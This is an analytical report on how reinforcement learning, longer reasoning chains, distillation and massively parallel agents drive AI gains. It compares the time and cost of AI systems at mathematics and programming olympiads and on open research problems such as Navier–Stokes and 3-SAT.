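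Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* had earlier compared the same two models and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. It attributed all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains with thinking switched off to training. But even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Ord's method attributes the benefit of those tokens to length. Epoch AI also used different units from Ord, expressing the gains as the increase in pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. It estimated a total increase of about tenfold, with a range of 1 to 100 times.

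Ord's split also depends on the order of the two changes. He adds the training first, at the base model's length, and then the longer chains. Suppose the base model were instead given 30 times as many tokens before any reinforcement learning. If it couldn't make good use of them, it would gain little, and most of the 34 points would count as an effect of training. Ord credits the training with teaching the model to use longer chains productively. The 82% is therefore the share of the gain that a customer gives up by not paying for long chains, rather than the share that would have been available without reinforcement learning.

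### Ten thousand times more training

Later in October 2025, Ord estimated how much reinforcement learning it takes to match the effect of longer thinking. He used the pair of charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement, each of which appears to cover a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more thinking raised accuracy on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so an equal gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude:

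increase in reinforcement learning ≈ (increase in thinking)²

By this estimate, it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more thinking, and about ten times more to match three times more thinking. Ord found a similar pattern in OpenAI's next model, o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3.

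Even at this exchange rate, scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because it was a small part of training. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, doing ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading developers were close to that point and would then have to rely more on longer thinking. He later suggested, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that they would also return to pretraining and combine it with reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

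Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of reasoning, but puts little weight on Ord's figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study, done at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used. If OpenAI's slope for reinforcement learning doubled, matching 100 times more thinking would take 100 times more reinforcement learning instead of 10,000 times more. Developers also had little reason to make this training efficient while it was still a small expense.

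Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises the separate objection that bigger jobs naturally take more tokens. If a model costs $5 to run on a job that takes a person one hour and $10 on a job that takes two, the cost has doubled, but the model isn't doing any more reasoning per hour of human work. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. The objection doesn't affect Ord's result for MATH, because both models were given the same problems, but it does make that result a poor guide to progress on longer jobs. Ord has separately compared models' hourly costs on those jobs.

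### Turning long reasoning into training data

Long reasoning doesn't have to remain a cost of every answer. In the forum discussion of Ord's argument, one reader objected that developers can collect it, filter it and use it for training, which turns a recurring cost into a one-off one. The process has four steps:

1. A model writes long attempts at a large number of questions.
2. A checker discards the wrong ones.
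3. The developer selects the most useful of the rest, for example the shortest correct attempt at each question.
4. The same model, or a smaller one, learns to reproduce the selected text.

The improved model can then write the attempts for the next round. AlphaGo Zero improved similarly, by learning to predict the moves that a long search would choose.

Training a model on another model's output is called distillation. DeepSeek used it while developing R1, collecting about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from an earlier stage of training and adding about 200,000 examples of other kinds of work. Creating the training examples took about 5,000 chip-hours, worth $10,000. DeepSeek also distilled R1's reasoning into several smaller models. A small model that copies long chains makes each token cheaper but may not write fewer tokens. To save tokens as well, a developer has to favour short chains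 in step 3 or train a model to answer without a thinking phase. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3, which has no thinking phase, was partly distilled from an early version of R1.

The possible savings are large. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same score, 88% fewer, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. We can't tell from this comparison how much distillation contributed, because the two models differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would measure one model before and after training on its own shortest correct reasoning chains.

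A developer can recover the one-off cost of distillation quickly. If distillation cuts a 40,000-token chain to 5,000 tokens, it saves $1.40 per question at $40 per million tokens. At that rate, a developer would recover a $1 million cost after about 714,000 questions. Shorter chains are one reason the price of reaching a given score falls from year to year.

Some chains can't be shortened this much. As He and colleagues showed, a few tokens can't replace a chain whose steps depend on one another. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their ability. It agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps, so a model that solves a new kind of problem may again need a long chain to do it. Distillation can then reduce the compute needed for that problem, but the next harder one starts out needing a lot.

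### Progress before and after reasoning models

Training records cover single models. Epoch AI tests whether reasoning changed the overall pace of progress using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Among models that set a record when they came out, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, while non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025. The trend line for reasoning models also started nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

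The lines are based on 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning ones. Epoch AI also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is in effect between two periods. It has no control group of developers who improved their models in the same years without adding reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference-time compute and reasoning tokens arrived within a few months of each other. Outsiders can't separate their effects because the leading developers don't disclose how much they spend on each.

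The same report found faster progress on three of four measures. The three are weighted towards mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked during reinforcement learning. The report found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily go undetected.

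The timing also leaves room for causes other than reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post about the time horizons that the evaluation group METR measures, dates the change in that trend to February or March and notes that several models without built-in chains of thought are on the faster trend. Epoch AI's own estimate for METR's data is October. With so few models, each of these dates could easily be off by several months.

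The index's record rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, with no slowdown after Ord's essays. That doesn't contradict his split, because much of the newer models' improvement may also come from longer chains of reasoning.

A comparison within one family of models comes closer to a controlled test. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one that thinks first and one that answers directly. The thinking version scores 144.8 on the index, about 6 points above the direct version's 139.0. The older non-reasoning line, extended to that month, would be about 11 points below the reasoning line. This suggests that roughly half of the gap came from improvements that also help models without a thinking phase. However, this is only one pair, and the direct version may have learned from examples of long reasoning.

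## Timed contests: olympiads and programming finals

Most benchmark results come without a time limit. Contests have one that human experts must also meet, so they offer the closest public comparison of speed between people and reasoning models. In 2024, the best AI system needed days for olympiad problems that students solve in hours. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were beating the best human contestants in the same number of hours, though they used far more hardware than any contestant.

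### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is for students under 20. It has six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions. Contestants write proofs, and graders award up to seven points for each, so a perfect score is 42.

Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard in 2024 with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four problems for 28 points. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. The systems solved one problem within minutes, but some of the others took far longer than the students are allowed.

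A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary English and wrote ordinary proofs. It solved five of the six problems perfectly within the 4.5-hour limit, earning 35 points and a gold-medal score. OpenAI's model solved the same five problems and got the same score. Both models missed the last problem, and Willison noted that only 6 of the 630 human contestants solved it completely. Five students had perfect scores that year, according to SpaceDaily's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

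The time fell five- to eightfold, from two or three days to nine hours, but this doesn't measure a gain in machine speed, because the 2025 system worked in a completely different way. It also explored several solutions at once and combined them, so the elapsed time understates how much computing it did. Google's announcement didn't say how many solutions ran in parallel or how much computing they took. Google had also given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on IMO problems. Students study past solutions too, but they can't take them into the exam. The IMO confirmed that the submitted proofs were correct but didn't check the system that produced them, so Google is the only source for the claim about time.

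In July 2026, seven of the 666 contestants at the IMO in Shanghai earned perfect scores, and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had too, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said that no language model had previously done this under the IMO's official judging. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reported that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished. The companies had their own deadline, which may not have matched the students' 4.5 hours per session, so the 2026 scores are better evidence of quality than of speed.

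### Time and price of an olympiad run

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 IMO problems to four AI systems and reported that each scored 42 points. He also reported times and costs for three of them. The software company Cline ran the same three models, among others, in its coding tool and reported the costs in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*.

| Model | Das: score | Das: time | Das: cost | Cline: score | Cline: cost |
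|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42 | 2.5 hours | $51 | 41 | $17.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 3.8 hours | $20 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Kimi K3 | 42 | 17.4 hours | $31 | 35 | $5.13 |

A student gets nine hours in total. Two of Das's runs fit comfortably within that limit, but Kimi K3 took nearly twice as long and would have needed to work on several problems at once to finish in time. Claude Fable 5, the fastest model, was also the most expensive, at about $20 per hour, compared with $5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than $2 for Kimi K3. At Fable 5.2's current rate of $40 per million output tokens, Fable 5's $51 bill would cover about 1.3 million tokens, or some 210,000 per problem. The real number was probably somewhat different, since part of the bill would be for input and Fable 5 may have been priced differently.

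Cline's prices are three to six times lower, partly because it listed only the price of the best run. It made several attempts with every model and kept the best score on each problem. A model that fully solves a problem half the time has an 87.5% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. A best-of-three table would therefore usually show full marks at the price of one attempt, although a customer would have to pay for all three.

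The set-ups also differed. Cline gave each model the problem, one instruction to submit its strongest complete solution, and a tool for submitting it. A set-up in which the model drafts, checks and rewrites its proofs can easily use several times as many tokens. Grading may explain some of the difference in scores. Two AI models graded Cline's proofs without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. Das's figures are probably the better guide to the cost of a complete run, and Cline's to the minimum cost when everything works the first time.

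The 12 cents in Cline's title is the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. Cline's run with Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much. However, the 30 points are the sum of DeepSeek's best results on each problem, so a typical single run could well have missed gold. Cline warns that a retry or small changes to the prompt can shift the scores. The median human score was 16, so even a run well short of 30 would have been good by human standards.

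### Nvidia at the 2026 informatics olympiad

The clearest account of how an AI system spends contest time comes from programming. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) has two five-hour sessions of three problems each. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks that the grading software marks separately, and the limit is still 50 submissions per problem. A version of o1 scored around the middle of the human field on the 2024 problems. In 2025, an OpenAI system outscored all but five of the 330 human participants.

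Nvidia ran a system on the 2026 informatics olympiad problems during the contest, before their public release. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that it scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human in a field of nearly 400, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The threshold for gold was 361.12.

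The system used a version of Nemotron-3-Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, and a procedure called GenCorrect. On each problem, GenCorrect goes through up to five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 candidate programs in parallel, and the system discards those that don't compile.
2. The system groups similar programs together and picks one from each of ten groups, so that the ten submissions try different things.
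3. The contest's grader marks the ten programs subtask by subtask.
4. The model receives the best score so far on every subtask, along with some earlier programs that complement each other. It chooses a subtask that still has points to gain, and the next round begins.

Nvidia changed the last round for the live contest. The model wrote 1,000 candidates instead of 200, along with small programs to generate test inputs. The system ran every candidate on 100 valid inputs, ranked the candidates with a scoring script the model had also written, and submitted the top ten. Including earlier rounds, the model wrote up to 1,800 candidates per problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest. If they were as long as an earlier configuration's answers to the 2025 problems, about 84,000 tokens each, the model wrote up to about 900 million tokens.

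Ficek and colleagues also tested the standard version of GenCorrect on the 2025 problems, for which the gold threshold was 438.3. These were the average scores of their general-purpose Ultra model:

| Method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 304 |
| One round: ten submissions chosen from up to 200 candidates | 344 |
| Five rounds: 50 submissions | 502 |
| 200 separate attempts, all marked | 505 |

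The first round's ten submissions scored far below the 505 points available in a batch of 200, so the system was failing to pick out good programs that it had probably already written. Feedback from the grader made up for this, and after five rounds the system had about as many points from 50 submissions as it would get by having 200 separate attempts marked. But some of the improvement must come from having 40 more submissions, and the paper has no comparison in which the model used all 50 without seeing marks.

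A smaller model with 30 billion parameters rose from 361 points after the first round to 468 after the fifth. It started 17 points ahead of the larger model and finished 34 behind. The larger model was evidently better at using the feedback, or at producing something new in response to it.

### A worse model that writes faster

Before the contest, Nvidia deliberately traded some of its model's accuracy for speed. It compressed the weights into a format that uses about four bits per number instead of 16, and had the model predict several tokens at a time. On the 2025 problems, the model's score on a single attempt fell from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points, while the number of tokens each chip generated per second, across all the chains it was handling, rose from 199 to 737.

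Nvidia gave up 6.6 points of accuracy per attempt to get 3.7 times as many tokens, then used the tokens to write more candidates, aiming for a higher final score. The trade probably helped, but no one reran the live contest with the slower, more accurate model. When Nvidia later ran the standard five-round procedure on the 2026 problems five times, the scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score lies inside that range, so the special preparations may have helped only a little. The range also extends slightly below Xu's 498.27, so the machine's win was likely but not certain.

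Rounds must run one after another, so the speed of each chain also matters. At 60 tokens per second, an 84,000-token answer takes about 23 minutes, and five rounds of such answers fit into a session with time left for slower chains and testing. At 10 tokens per second, one answer takes 2 hours 20 minutes and only two rounds fit. On the 2025 problems, the Ultra model didn't pass the gold threshold until its third round. A slower system with more chips could generate as many candidates, but fewer of them could use the grader's feedback from earlier rounds, so generation speed limits the quality of the final result.

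The result is unofficial because Nvidia's system wasn't an IOI contestant and nobody from the IOI supervised the run. But Nvidia had only one live attempt, so it couldn't choose the best of several, and the problems were too new to be in the training data. The system also followed the same rules as human contestants on internet access, submissions and time. Ficek and colleagues call it a comparison under those limits "rather than an equal-resource comparison", since the run used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 chips.

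### The university programming finals

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three share one computer for five hours. The 2025 World Finals had 12 problems. A team gets credit for a problem only when its program passes every hidden test, and each failed attempt at a problem it eventually solves adds 20 minutes to its penalty time.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC finals. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no human team solved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI's system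 received the problems in the same PDF as the students and had the same time limit. Willison (2025) reports that the models could run their programs to test them but had no internet access.

GPT-5 produced 11 of OpenAI's 12 solutions, and an unreleased experimental model solved the remaining problem, the hardest, on its ninth submission. A human team could also have submitted nine times, with added penalty time, but its members would have had to write all nine programs on one shared keyboard.

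Nvidia's later tests on the same 12 problems suggest that the form of the feedback matters. With GenCorrect, the Ultra model solved 9.0 problems on average after one round and 9.6 after two, and then stopped improving. On the IOI problems, it had kept gaining for longer. ICPC's grader reports only whether a program passes, whereas the IOI's also shows which parts of the problem the program gets right. A model that fails an ICPC problem therefore learns little about what to change. (The ceiling may also play a role, since an average of 9.6 out of 12 leaves only the hardest problems.)

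ICPC scheduled the 2026 World Finals for Dubai, starting on 15 November. As of early December, no AI results from the finals appear to be public.

### The AtCoder finals

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites about a dozen of the world's best competitors to each division of its World Tour Finals. The algorithm division has problems with exact solutions, similar to those at the IOI. The heuristic division has one open-ended problem for which nobody knows the best answer, and contestants compete to find the best solution they can before time runs out.

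The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours. OpenAI, which also sponsored the event, entered a model in an exhibition match that AtCoder called "Humans vs AI". The model led for most of the day but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, whose score was about 9.5% higher. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* quotes him as saying he was "completely exhausted" at the end.

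In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions. The heuristic contest now ran over two days, with a problem the organisers had chosen to suit humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* required five minutes between submissions and allowed none between 22:00 and 08:00, but the overnight ban doesn't by itself stop a machine from computing while human contestants sleep.

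Dębiak guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score, though he stressed how uncertain this was. If he is right, much of the machine's lead in this contest came from speed, because people could have found equally good solutions with more time. The algorithm final is harder to interpret this way.

That contest lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI solved them all, for 8,300 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The runner-up scored 4,300, which must have come from the two 900-point problems and one of the 2,500-point problems. No human solved problems C or E. Some of the 12 finalists might have solved them with another day, but nobody has tested this.

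OpenAI's system would have scored 3,300 points with a one-hour limit, and it earned another 5,000 by continuing to work. It solved the first three problems in under an hour, the time it typically needed for an entire earlier contest. After two hours, it had made several unsuccessful attempts at D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later in the contest. Dębiak said that AI had passed the stage where it either finds a solution quickly or is completely helpless.

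It is less clear what the system did in those hours. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to scale up computing during the contest. The system may have learned from its failed attempts or kept making fresh ones until one worked. Even with no memory of earlier hours, a system with a 25% chance of solving a problem in each hour would solve it within three hours 58% of the time, so a late success alone doesn't show whether the system was building on its earlier work.

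OpenAI has not said what its wins cost, but the cost is known for a smaller contest, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. The Tokyo company Sakana AI won it against 804 human participants with an agent that combined several leading models from other developers and spent about $1,300 on computing in four hours. Sakana AI reports that the agent found a better algorithm than the one the problem setters had in mind, so at least part of its advantage came from its choice of algorithm.

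### What an equal clock equalises

AI systems with the same contest deadline can complete different amounts of reasoning because they generate tokens at different speeds. In five hours, a single chain of reasoning can reach about 1.1 million tokens at 60 tokens per second and 13.5 million at 750, a roughly twelvefold difference.

A time limit also doesn't restrict the number of attempts. The IOI allows 50 submissions per problem, which stops a system from using the grader to check thousands of guesses, but it can't limit how many programs the system writes and discards before submitting. Nvidia's Ultra model raised its score on the 2025 problems from 304 points to 502 by writing many programs and learning from the marks. No individual contestant can write programs in such numbers or organise the work in this way.

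Money and energy are unlimited too. If Nvidia used all 760 chips for both sessions, that would be 7,600 chip-hours, which would cost $38,000 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the whole set would draw just over a megawatt, roughly what 10,000 resting people use. These are upper estimates, because 760 was the peak, but even a tenth of that would be far more than any contestant uses. The IMO runs show that a strong result doesn't always take so much. By Das's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score for $20 in less than half the students' time, and no plausible adjustment for electricity or hardware would make that result seem to depend on massive computing power.

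AtCoder has had to decide what AI use is fair among its human contestants, many of whom want to use it. In its rules for heuristic contests, AtCoder (2025) warned that heavily automated use could create a "pay-to-win" structure, with money and computing power influencing the results. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) keeps a ban in the longer contests on scripts that generate many AI outputs and select among them by score, which is almost exactly what GenCorrect does. At the end of July, AtCoder added that it was considering separate divisions for humans alone and for humans with AI.

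Requiring equal resources would also be a strange standard, because a contestant couldn't use a megawatt of power to score more points. Someone who needs a working program by five o'clock doesn't care how many failed programs the system wrote first, so time and cost are the right comparison for them. For anyone asking whether the machine thinks better than the best human, it might be fairer to compare its 10,800 candidate programs with the whole field of contestants. The IOI could add up the best human score on every subtask at the 2026 olympiad, as GenCorrect does with its own submissions. With nearly 400 contestants, the total would almost certainly exceed Xu's 498.27 and might well exceed 535.4.

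## Case reports: research problems with no time limit

Unlike a contest problem, an open research problem has no known solution, and nobody knows whether one can be found. A company can keep paying for attempts as long as it likes. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described several runs on problems that experts had failed to solve, and for some runs they gave the number of agents, hours and tokens.

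### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where speeds grow without bound in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving the problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth outside force can create a singularity in a fluid that starts at rest. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

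OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the order of events:

1. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set agents to work on all the open ones and a few others, using an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.
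3. Staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
4. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 finished the proof.
5. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share each group's most useful insights with other groups. They also switched to a version of the model that had been trained further during the run.

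The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to earlier human work. Scientific American describes a method called forcing, in which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa looked for singularities using the outside force, a term most experts leave out of the problem. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic began using this method about a year before OpenAI's announcement. In August, with help from Anthropic's models, they used it to prove that the Euler equations can also break down under an outside force. Buckmaster says OpenAI began using the method after hearing of this unpublished work, but OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it.

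The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens, that would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI doesn't sell the internal model, but its executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Across all the problems, the agents used about 300 billion tokens, which Willison prices at $15 million.

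### Agent-hours and expert-hours

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is 440 working years. The figure is approximate because staff moved agents around during the run and the group may not have had 10,000 members from the start.

The agents' 440 years of work should not be equated with 440 years of work by an expert. An agent wrote about 148,000 tokens per hour on average, or some 110,000 words, while a mathematician might write a page in that time and make more progress. The agents were also copies of the same model, so many of them probably had the same ideas and made the same mistakes. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, about three per agent per hour, which would have reduced the duplication but not removed it. A person who studied one problem for 440 years could also use everything learned along the way, while each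 agent had less than four days.

The conversion therefore depends on how much expert work an agent does in an hour, which nobody has measured. The run did 4.4 years of expert work if an agent-hour equals 1% of an expert-hour, and 4,400 years if it equals ten expert-hours. Experts' own attempts don't settle the rate, because nobody recorded their hours and they hadn't solved the problem. The Euler result offers a loose comparison. OpenAI's agents spent about 5,000 agent-hours on it, or 2.5 working years, while Buckmaster and Alpöge took about a year between them. But the two teams proved different versions, and the human team had AI help.

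Even machine runs differ in how much an agent does in an hour. Anthropic describes a run on the Riemann zeta function in which a research version of Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, or up to 2,160 agent-hours. The whole project used 31 million output tokens. If all the subagents worked throughout, that is about 14,000 tokens per agent-hour, a tenth of the Navier–Stokes figure.

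The Navier–Stokes run relied heavily on having many agents work at once. One agent writing nonstop at the same rate would need about 100 years to produce 130 billion tokens, and even at 750 tokens per second it would need five and a half years. Much of that text must have been failed attempts, so a single agent might have found a proof with far fewer tokens. But OpenAI got its answer in four days by running thousands of agents in parallel, and it could choose how many to run only because it had the hardware.

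### 3-SAT and local smoothing

In 3-SAT, a computer has to choose true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that no method has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, but Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives one.

An internal Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many agents took part or how long they ran, but a single chain at 60 tokens per second could write that many tokens in 65 hours. The whole 3-SAT run used about as many tokens as the average Navier–Stokes agent, or roughly one nine-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total.

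OpenAI's model found its own refutation of ETH on the same day. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the faster of the model's two algorithms tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result changes what theorists know about the difficulty of 3-SAT, but this algorithm won't solve any real instance faster.

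According to the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, extreme focusing of waves is always brief, so there is much less of it at a typical moment than in the worst case. 杨 (2026) notes in a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, that Guth, Wang and Zhang had proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension by constructing a new auxiliary equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about how little space is needed to turn a needle around.

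张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and finished the Lean version the next day. Those dates show how long it took to check the proof, but not how long it took to find it. Checking can take much longer. OpenAI had a proof of the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, on 18 September but didn't finish formally verifying it until 16 October.

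The table uses $50 per million output tokens throughout to make the runs comparable. The actual costs are unknown.

| Result | Elapsed time | Agents | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | About 10,000 | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| Euler, no outside force | About 50 hours | Nearly 100 | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| 3-SAT | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 14 million | $700 |
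| Zeta function bound | 1.5 days, plus an earlier session | About 60 | 31 million | $1,550 |
| Local smoothing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |

### The runs that failed

One success shows that a long run can solve a problem that defeated experts, but estimating how often this happens, and what resources it takes on average, also requires data on failures. Anthropic's account of its zeta run is unusual because it includes some. An employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The employee told it to try again and sent encouragement such as "keep going". The second session produced a new lower bound, which is a useful partial result but not a proof.

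Most announcements start from the successes, which makes the success rate hard to estimate. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results", which could have come from 20 attempts or 2,000. A larger release on 6 October allows a better estimate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the release at 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, or 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, so it claimed full solutions to about 6% of all the problems the model was given. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

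If each failed attempt also used three hours, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of Pro thinking for every problem in the release. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result cost $100 to $1,000. Including the failures would raise that to $1,100 to $11,000, which would still be cheap for an open problem, but failures may well have run longer than successes. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three faulty proofs and repaired 14 others, and 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs.

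The day after the release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate (Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*). The count of 4,000 problems partly addresses that complaint, but the rate still depends on how OpenAI chose them. In February, OpenAI attempted ten problems from First Proof, a challenge in which outsiders chose problems they had already solved, so the company couldn't pick an easy set. It believed that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. Five out of ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 80%, and the model is now old.

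It is also hard to know how much effort experts had put into a problem. After an earlier OpenAI proof, for which the prompt allowed up to 64 parallel agents, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on a problem. He expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. A lack of effort might help explain why 14 million tokens were enough for 3-SAT, since most theorists believed the hypothesis and had little reason to look for a counterexample. That explanation doesn't fit every case. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), the computer scientist Henry Yuen describes spending a couple of years on a subject that OpenAI's model then advanced.

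### Work that is hard to check

Models do less well on some ordinary research jobs. Epoch AI tests them on tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in that test met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

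On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model with that preference could write a hundred drafts and still submit a poor one, because, as in parallel sampling, it has to choose among them, and it has no test suite to help. Epoch AI compared models rather than computation budgets, so the results don't directly measure how much extra computation helps, but they suggest why it might not improve the answer.

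A proof is easier to judge because each step either follows or doesn't. Marcus suggested that OpenAI's system might just be a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can verify answers. The order in which the proofs appeared is some evidence against the simplest version of this idea. For Navier–Stokes, 3-SAT and local smoothing, OpenAI's models produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language before there was a Lean version. So the models must have recognised promising arguments without a complete formal check, although they may have learned to do this by training on problems with checkable answers. In the zeta run, the subagents also reviewed one another's work and ran thousands of numerical checks.

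The comparison with Epoch AI's tasks is still confounded, because the mathematical results came from unreleased models, sometimes with thousands of agents, whereas Epoch AI tested models that anyone can buy. Isolating the effect of checking would require giving the same model the same budget on similar tasks with and without a reliable checker.

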